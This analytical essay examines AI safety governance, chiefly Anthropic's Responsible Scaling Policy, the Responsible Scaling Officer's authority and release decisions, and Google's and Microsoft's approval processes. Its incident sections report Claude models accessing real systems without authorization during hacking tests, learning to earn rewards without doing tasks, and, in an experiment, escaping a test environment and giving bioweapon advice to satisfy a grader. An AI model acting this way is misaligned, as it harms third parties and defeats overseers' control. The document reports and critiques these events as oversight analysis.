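Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both kept the central promise, describing the RSP as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not build those measures in time, it would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

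Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter standards are in the second group, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its own goals, which are "not hard commitments".

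| Version | Condition for going ahead | The RSO's best ground for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Safeguards that match the model's safety level | A required test or safeguard is missing |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | A convincing case that the model is well below the thresholds, or the required safeguards | The case is weak, or a required safeguard is missing |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | An adequate risk assessment, with an explanation of why the benefits justify the risks | The assessment is inadequate, or the risks are not worth taking |

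In 2025, an RSO who found that Heron lacked a required safeguard could have told the chief executive that the policy forbade the launch. The chief executive would then have had to fix the problem or ask the board to change the policy. Under version 3.4, the RSO has to argue that Heron's risks outweigh its benefits, and the chief executive can disagree without violating the policy. The RSO still has the approval right, but its effect now depends much more on the officer's judgment and stubbornness.

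One advantage of the new wording is that a determined RSO can now refuse a model because the overall case for its safety is unconvincing, even if the model has every safeguard on an old list. Such a model could still be dangerous in a way that was not foreseen when the list was written.

Anthropic also retained two firm promises to delay what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that can replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor has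 a comparable model, which is when the pressure to compromise on safety would be greatest.

### The argument for giving up the commitment

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and some of its influence. Anthropic accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

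One objection is that every developer can reason the same way. If each of five companies would stop only if the others did, all five continue, and each can truthfully describe its own contribution as small. The old commitment was meant to break this deadlock by having one company stop first. Anthropic still hopes to influence the others by example and by lobbying for rules that would bind everyone, but it no longer offers to stop alone.

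Whether a halt by Anthropic would improve safety depends on how others respond. Customers might move to a competitor, leaving the world no safer and Anthropic weaker. Or governments and other developers might be pushed to act after seeing a leading company halt its main product. Nobody has tested this, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own importance.

A more practical argument for the rewrite is that the old rule depended on knowing whether a model had crossed a threshold, which was getting harder. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one threshold for automated research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had also found lists of required safeguards too rigid for future models. If the old rule already depended on a subjective judgment, the RSO lost less in February than the change in wording suggests.

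In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also promised more transparency and accountability. The Risk Reports are an improvement because outsiders can now read why the company thinks a risk is worth taking and criticize its reasoning. The RSO must approve that reasoning and might hesitate to approve a poor argument that experts will examine. But the old commitment called for the company to stop, whereas publishing its reasoning restrains it only as far as it fears embarrassment.

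Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could pause even when none of its remaining promises applied, which readers had been unsure the new text allowed. The current policy adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer. An RSO could quote this to the chief executive, but the wording only requires Anthropic to consider a pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his November essay proposing new legislation, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that developers had to slow down enough to be safe. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company can therefore hold models back without a rule that forces it to, but the old commitment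 was meant for situations in which its chief executive would prefer not to.

### Thresholds that keep moving

Anthropic put five versions of the RSP into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, after four in the previous 29 months. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, where the chief executive decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework. To loosen the rules a week before a launch, Anthropic's chief executive would need the board's agreement and, on the natural reading, the RSO's. But the public may get no warning, because Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

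Some revisions were minor, but the definition of a highly capable model became significantly narrower. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) counted the threshold as crossed if AI's contribution plausibly doubled the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without it. Since July, progress also has to be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI.

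An example with invented numbers shows how the April and July definitions differ. Anthropic measures progress by "effective scaleup", which combines more computing power with better algorithms. Suppose the fastest past rate was ninefold a year, and progress would now be fourfold a year without AI's help but is sixteenfold with it. That is two years of unaided progress in one year (4 × 4 = 16), so the model could meet the April definition. The July definition would require 81-fold progress (9 × 9), so the model would not meet it unless it could also replace all of Anthropic's researchers.

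Anthropic changed the threshold so that it would mark the point where AI starts to improve itself at a runaway pace. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the existing trend may continue. But the promises to delay and the automatic requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report apply only to highly capable models, so raising the threshold postpones them all. The RSO is one of the two people who propose such changes, and also applies them.

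### Who has held the post

Both known Responsible Scaling Officers were co-founders of Anthropic. Sam McCandlish was the first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. The article *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds* reported the change at the time. Neither version 3.4 of the policy nor Anthropic's web page of policy changes names the current officer, so it is unclear whether Kaplan still has the job.

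A co-founder is in some ways a good choice for the role. Amodei would find it hard to dismiss Kaplan quietly, and Kaplan's resignation over a launch would be front-page news. A junior compliance manager with the same written powers would have much less influence.

A co-founder who serves as RSO is not independent of the company. A chief science officer in the role has to judge models built by colleagues and perhaps by his own staff, and he stands to lose a great deal of money if a delay hurts the business. The founders will also have voting power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other co-founders will belong to a company that holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The seven presumably include McCandlish and Kaplan, since *Ben Mann is missing from the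 seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) identifies Mann as the co-founder left out.

Anthropic bars outside organizations that formally review a Risk Report, and the individuals who do the work, from having a financial interest in the company. Those individuals also may not be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic wants reviewers whose success does not depend on pleasing it. The RSP sets no such conditions for the RSO, and no employee with shares could meet them.

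The policy also does not require the Responsible Scaling Officer to ignore money when deciding on safety, as members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee must. Anthropic's filing describes the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The LTBT is more independent than the RSO, but it has less power over any single launch. Its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic and to bring expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board's directors.

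Under the RSP, the LTBT receives every approved Risk Report, and the board must consult it on changes to the policy. Version 3.2, in April 2026, added regular briefings and let the LTBT demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. The LTBT must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, so the company cannot choose a sympathetic reviewer on its own. The trustees also comment publicly at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

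An outside review usually comes too late to affect a launch. Reviewers get the Risk Report within a week after the board and the LTBT do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments could arrive 37 days after the trustees first saw the report, and the chief executive and the RSO would already have approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the report goes to the board and the LTBT.

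The LTBT can withhold its approval only when a Risk Report depends heavily on marginal risk. In every other case, the RSP gives it no power to order a halt, overrule the RSO or choose the RSO. If the trustees thought that Amodei had sidelined the RSO, they could replace the directors they elect, and the new directors could then give Amodei orders or dismiss him. This threat is serious, but carrying it out would be slow. It could also fail badly, as OpenAI's experience suggests: its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned as CEO within days.

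Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the LTBT if the employees side with them, and that the LTBT would run Anthropic only once enough founders had left. He also thought it looked more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its formal powers fit that view, since most concern directors, reports and reviewers.

### Reporting a breach, including by the officer

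Employees who think Anthropic has broken the RSP can report it to the RSO, anonymously or by name, and must also have the option of going to an executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic has to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including unfounded ones. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it has to notify the board promptly and may tell the public. In March 2026, Anthropic published expanded reporting rules, which also let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

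A complaint about the RSO follows a separate route and goes to at least one board member. This prevents the officer from suppressing an accusation that they approved a model without reading the evidence. Anthropic also promises protection from retaliation to anyone who makes a report.

The policy has no matching rule for a complaint about the chief executive. Suppose Dario Amodei pressed the RSO to approve Heron, and an engineer found out. The engineer could report it to the RSO, who had just given in, or to another executive, who probably answers to Amodei. Either should pass it on, and the board would see it in the next quarterly update at the latest. But ordinary board meetings are also about a quarter apart, and Heron would have been on sale for most of that time. The directors would then hear the complaint at a meeting chaired by Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief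 executive's sister.

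## Anthropic's release decisions under the Responsible Scaling Officer

Jared Kaplan had been Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) for about seven months when the company launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Perrigo (2025) called the launch the "first real test" of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under the policy, Anthropic had promised since 2023 to hold back certain models until it had safety measures to match their dangers.

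### Claude Opus 4 and the bioweapons question

In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company's modeling suggested someone might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 was such a model but could not rule it out, so it launched the model with ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step. These protections limited what the model would do on a narrow range of weapons topics and made its weights harder to steal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before release.

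Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had authority over the release of Opus 4, and they approved it on the condition that the required safeguards were in place. The rules imposed this condition because Anthropic could not show that the model was well below the danger threshold. Kaplan did not have to prove that the model could help make a weapon, because the rules treated an unclear result much like a bad one.

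Anthropic had changed one of those rules eight days earlier. Version 2.2 of the policy, dated May 14, narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer required Anthropic to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to the systems that handle them. The change has a practical justification, since few companies can stop a determined thief whose job requires that access. But Kaplan is one of the two people who propose changes to the policy, so he helped lower the standard and then helped judge whether Opus 4 met it. Outsiders can't tell whether the launch would have met the old standard.

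Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also criticizes Anthropic over its 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that the 2025 policy had broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had promised. When Obsolete asked what a commitment means if the company can walk it back without public scrutiny, a spokesperson disagreed that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time" and pointed to the defined process for changes. That process prevents one executive from rewriting the rules alone, but it still allows a change made to suit a launch if the board agrees.

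### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release it to the public. In the system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities" and said a limited set of partners would use it for defensive cybersecurity. The program, Project Glasswing, had launch partners and about 40 other organizations.

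The worry was that people would use the model for hacking. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that anyone with a credit card could have used it to find unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software, including every major operating system and browser. Giving the model to defenders first let them find and fix some of those flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic said that withholding the model was a separate judgment and not a result of RSP requirements. That fits the policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore made its most restrictive publicly known release decision outside the framework that the RSO applies.

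In October, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticized Anthropic, and listed the delay of Mythos among the steps that had cost the company a lot of business and made the world safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these steps were costly, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them. Amodei counts the delay among Anthropic's achievements, so he probably did not need an RSO to impose it.

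### What the RSO decided about Mythos

The RSO had a part in assessing the model. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary of the system card, staff ran capability evaluations and collected internal feedback, and then the RSO made a determination. The evidence included outside experts' attacks on the model's safeguards and trials of how much it helped people with dangerous tasks. Staff tested several snapshots of the model because its abilities changed during training.

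The Responsible Scaling Policy also required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how Mythos Preview changed its risk analysis, because the model was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the February Risk Report. Anthropic wrote that it generally puts such updates through the same internal process as a full Risk Report, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the document and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are told afterwards. The policy does not require this process for updates, so Anthropic could stop using it without amending the policy.

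In its update on Mythos Preview's alignment, Anthropic noted that staff used the model heavily while few customers had access. It described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The timing of this risk discussion was disputed. The policy required it when Anthropic publicly deployed the model, and Anthropic seems to have treated April 7 as that date. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the discussion came late because launch partners had access well before then. Anthropic could respond that the deployment became public only on April 7, when the 40 additional organizations got access. The critic considered this defense and called it unprincipled, since Anthropic clearly counts some limited releases as public.

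Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes this kind of judgment call. The critic has a point, because the rule is meant to let outsiders read about the dangers of a much stronger model when other companies start using it. But most people wouldn't call a model public when only a handful of partners are testing it under contract.

### The check before internal use

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 42 days before the announcement. According to the system card, they received an early version after "a successful alignment review". The RSP gives the RSO no specific role in that review, though the RSO's right to approve "deployment decisions" could also cover internal deployment.

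Version 3.0 of the policy also took effect on February 24, the first day of Mythos Preview's internal use, and Anthropic released its first Risk Report the same day. Some readers asked why the report did not discuss the model. The policy required the report to cover an internal model only once Anthropic had determined that the model could pose significant additional risks. Anthropic could say that it had not yet made that determination, although staff had presumably learned a good deal about the model in order to review it.

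### How access widened

About two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a comparable new model in two forms. In the system card for both, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing.

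As with Opus 4, Anthropic released a model it considered dangerous by adding protections. Those protections are very important because anyone who finds a reliable way around Fable 5's filters has something close to Mythos 5.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Mythos 5 before its release. On June 9, METR (2026) reported that it had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, though it sometimes misread detailed instructions. The tasks were not hard enough for METR to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded from the available evidence that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with existing trends and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Whoever approved the release therefore had to rely on a judgment about trends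 as well as the test results.

Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it had released. In their system card, it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change, as it had in the August Risk Report, to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests.

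Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 after July 15, the last day the August Risk Report covers. The chief executive and the RSO must sign off on the full report for these models, which is not due until February 2027. Until then, the formal basis for their release is the RSO's general duty to approve deployment decisions, along with any separate risk analysis the models required.

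### Test incidents and pauses in 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that it wasn't.

Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth case, involving Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

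Anthropic's first search for such incidents, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed one from January involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company found the transcripts containing it in August, while collecting material for METR. They came from another set in which the model had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. For about seven months, nobody with authority to approve a model could have taken the January incident into account.

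Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) described what the company had stopped in response and several earlier interruptions that it had not linked to any incident at the time.

| What Anthropic stopped or undid | When | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Mythos Preview's training | February | Three days of training discarded | The model was learning to earn rewards without doing the task |
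| Changes to the environments used in reinforcement learning | April | About a month | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them |
| Most new product features | Spring | Until teams met set security goals, mostly by early summer | Defenses were not keeping up with the models |
| Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | After the July disclosures | Resumed by August 31 | Partners needed safer test environments |
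| Internal hacking tests | After the July disclosures | Briefly | Anthropic needed better isolation and monitoring |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | After the July disclosures | Several weeks, and longer for some | The same |

An environment is a practice task with its tools and scoring. If a faulty environment lets a model score well only by cheating, the model learns to cheat. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. It later trained a model on 80 faulty environments as an experiment. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same hacking simulations.

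Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic describes a narrower pause, limited to the riskier environments, and does not mention stopping all training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing parts of their work, but neither was stopping.

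The August post does not attribute any of these pauses to the RSO. It says the security team started the company-wide security effort in April, which moved about 150 product engineers to other work. The RSO may well have been involved, since the job includes making sure the policy gets enough resources. The post also says human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. An officer who relied on those reviewers would have heard about fewer problems than the automated monitors detected.

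None of the summer measures withdrew a model from customers. On August 31, partners still had access to Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, and Anthropic was writing safety practices for them. On November 30, Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. This announcement, too, came from the chief executive.

### The model Anthropic did not plan to release

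The August Risk Report also disclosed an internal model called "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic had no plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Model 2 would be evidence that the RSO stopped a release only if somebody at Anthropic had wanted to launch it. Developers train many models that they never mean to sell, and Axios quoted the report's reference to a "standard R&D process".

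### METR's reviews of the Risk Report

The August Risk Report gives the best public view of the evidence on which the RSO signs off. On October 20, METR published an outside review of the report's misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all of its own conclusions.

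Anthropic argued that risk was low partly because its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm without anyone noticing. It also argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that its monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

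METR's criticism does not show that the chief executive and the RSO were wrong to approve the report. A report can support the conclusion that risk is low without ruling out misalignment, because a misaligned model with modest abilities poses only a modest danger. This argument weakens as models become more capable, so the RSO will increasingly have to rely on the evidence that METR found inadequate.

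The RSO sees more than the public does, including the withheld examples and colleagues' objections. The report also disclosed several lapses, including the one described in the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists others, including a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behavior and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The RSO had learned of these problems by August but may not have known about them when Anthropic approved the models concerned.

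One of the report's reviewers was a Claude model, Mythos 5. Anthropic gave a copy of it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review the risk assessment, The Next Web reported. A model that can read that much may catch mistakes that busy people miss. But Mythos 5 was also one of the models under assessment, and if it were misaligned, there would be good reason to distrust its review.

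### Automated research and the missing evidence

METR had found a similar weakness in the February Risk Report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed in an updated review.

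For the August report, Anthropic gave METR much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, the RSO and the chief executive approved a report that wrongly placed the models below that threshold.

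METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check that evidence themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair concern, because methods for speeding up AI research would be dangerous if careless developers had them. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

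Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this kind of secrecy holds back the whole field. AI companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Until that changes, an outside reviewer can report only whether it finds the company's judgment convincing, and the RSO's approval is a judgment of the same kind.

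METR's two autumn reviews appeared 67 and 83 days after the Risk Report. That was too late to affect the decisions they examined, though they may influence the RSO's next one. Anthropic has since announced terms that give independent evaluators more access to information, and METR expects those terms to govern its later work.

### Has the officer ever refused a release?

None of these decisions shows the RSO refusing a release that others at Anthropic wanted. The RSO and the chief executive agreed to launch Opus 4 with extra protections. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for reasons outside the RSP, and its chief executive was proud of the delay. The training pauses followed problems that nobody at the company seems to have disputed.

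The lack of publicly known refusals is only weak evidence that the RSO would never refuse. Suppose a firm RSO would block 1 launch in 20, and the public would hear about half of those refusals. Each launch would then have a 2.5 percent chance of producing a publicly known refusal, and the chance of hearing about none in eight launches would be about 82 percent. With an RSO who approved everything, it would be 100 percent. These numbers are invented, but outsiders would need to see many more launches to tell the two officers apart.

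An RSO can also stop a model without formally refusing it, by privately telling the team that the evidence is too weak. The team would then run more tests or improve the filters, and the eventual approval would not show that the RSO had objected.

Anthropic's reporting rules make a refusal by the RSO hard to see. A Risk Report must cover publicly available models and some that staff use internally, so it can omit a model that the RSO blocked before either stage. The policy requires Anthropic to explain how it made certain decisions between reports to use models internally, and whether those decisions still look reasonable, but it doesn't require the same for models the RSO turned down.

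## Who can stop a release at Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

At Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI, managers decide when a model is ready for release. The boards are less involved in individual launches than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is. The companies differ mainly in how precisely they identify the managers. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026.

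All five companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to assign responsibility for these commitments inside the company. Each then published a frontier safety framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks, including these five.

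### Google's Launch Review forum

Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's Gemini models, has a Launch Review forum that "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February. Other forums review the applications that Google builds on those models. The report describes the Launch Review forum in only part of one sentence and does not cover who sits on it, who appoints its members or what happens when they disagree.

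Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also requires "the appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds goes to outside users. That body is presumably the Launch Review forum, but the framework doesn't identify it. Its one-paragraph governance section says Google has clearly defined everyone's responsibilities, but doesn't state what they are.

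*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, called the framework's governance section "thin" and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment. It described version 3.1 as an improvement overall, mainly because of stronger security and a new set of lower thresholds that trigger some checks earlier.

### What the two safety councils can decide

Google DeepMind also has two older councils. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council. It evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams responsible, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council, which analyzes extreme risks from artificial general intelligence and makes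 "recommendations on safety measures" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

As described, both councils are advisory. A product team would be unwise to ignore a council run by the chief operating officer, but neither description requires the team to wait for a council before launching.

An earlier version of the framework, Version 2.0, took effect on February 4, 2025, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies. When a model came close enough to a threshold to set off an alert, that version required company bodies to approve the response plan, and it gave the two councils as examples. Version 3.1 mentions neither council, so outsiders can no longer hold Google to getting their approval, though the councils may still approve such plans.

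A third body, the AGI Futures Council, is made up of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on long-term opportunities and risks, so serving on it doesn't give board members a vote on a launch.

### What Google's approval covers

Suppose Google's staff test the imaginary model Heron and conclude that it has reached the framework's threshold for cyberattacks. They build safeguards, try to get around them, and assess the remaining risk. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument that Heron is safe enough to deploy. The governance function then decides whether to release Heron outside the company.

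Google's own staff can use Heron in the meantime. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, the framework requires this approval only for external deployment. Models that could automate AI research or undermine human control also need approval for "high-risk" internal use, though Google decides which uses are high-risk.

None of these approvals covers training, with one possible exception. The framework treats a model above a threshold as acceptable for "further development" only if its weights are secure enough. On a strict reading, poor security would be a reason to stop development. But Google can judge its security adequate on the grounds that it matches what other companies apply to similar models, and the framework does not specify who would order the stop.

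Google's approval rule handles small trials better than the old joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft did. Google can skip the full assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers, but only if the governance function, rather than the launch team, first agrees that the risk is acceptable.

Upgrades are easier to release. A later version of a model needs a new assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier case for safety. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) shows how often Google can face the decision of whether to reassess. The Launch Review forum probably approved each of those releases, but it may have relied on an assessment written for an earlier model.

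Google's framework also lets the company conclude, without extra approval, that releasing a model adds little risk if another company already sells an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. Anthropic uses the same argument, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve when the argument plays a major role.

### How Google released Gemini 4 Argon

In the autumn of 2026, Google temporarily withheld its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from most customers. By October 1 it was giving the model to vetted security specialists in its Fairwind Program (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan were to get access next. Google said it had to release abilities at this level in phases to do so safely, and that it was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers.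 It was also participating in the US government's voluntary program for access to models before release.

The specialists and Google's internal teams were to receive a version without guardrails against hacking, much as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. The most dangerous version therefore went out first, so deciding who counted as a trusted defender mattered at least as much as setting the date of the general launch.

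Zorz attributes these choices to Google without naming a person or committee. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. Its opening headings cover training, safeguards, trusted access, outside testing and the main areas of risk, but none concerns who approved the release. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that linking claims to evidence with more discipline matters more than writing longer reports, and that developers should attach claims about risk to an accountable decision process. Google could have partly done this by naming the forum that approved Argon and the date of approval.

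Google said more about its safeguards. Before the broad release, it said it was strengthening protections against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that testers inside and outside the company had tried to break them. Zorz reported that Google also said monitors track Argon's reasoning and actions and stop execution when needed. These monitors can interrupt a task, but someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a general release.

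### Pressure on Google's reviewers

Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind since August 2026 and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Demis Hassabis, previously the unit's chief executive, became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Either Kavukcuoglu or Pichai could probably overrule the Launch Review forum, since its members presumably work under them.

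Some DeepMind staff saw the change as a further loss of independence for the unit. In a memo to staff, Pichai called for Google to "accelerate all this work". Google's best models were then behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A reviewer who wanted to hold back a model that autumn would have been going against Pichai's request.

In Google's longest delay of the year, Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines, and three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding ability, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). No one has shown that the delay was a safety decision, and a model can be months late without anyone having used their authority to stop it.

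In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The activist group PauseAI published their letter. Because the safety information came late, outsiders could not check whether Google had done a serious internal review, but the delay does not prove that the review was late too.

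Google has withdrawn a model from one of its services at least once. In November 2025 it removed Gemma, a small model with downloadable weights, from its AI Studio website after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Developers could still use the model in other ways. The complaint came from outside the company, months after release, so the episode is little evidence of who could have stopped the release.

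### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework gives the final decision on deploying a high-risk model to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance program, "or their delegates", so such a model can't be deployed without their approval. Staff send them the test results and a recommendation, in which they have to argue that the safeguards are adequate and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

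An executive outside the product teams may be willing to disappoint them, but the framework's weak point is that it doesn't prevent that executive from delegating the decision to someone less senior or closer to the launch. It also doesn't name the executives.

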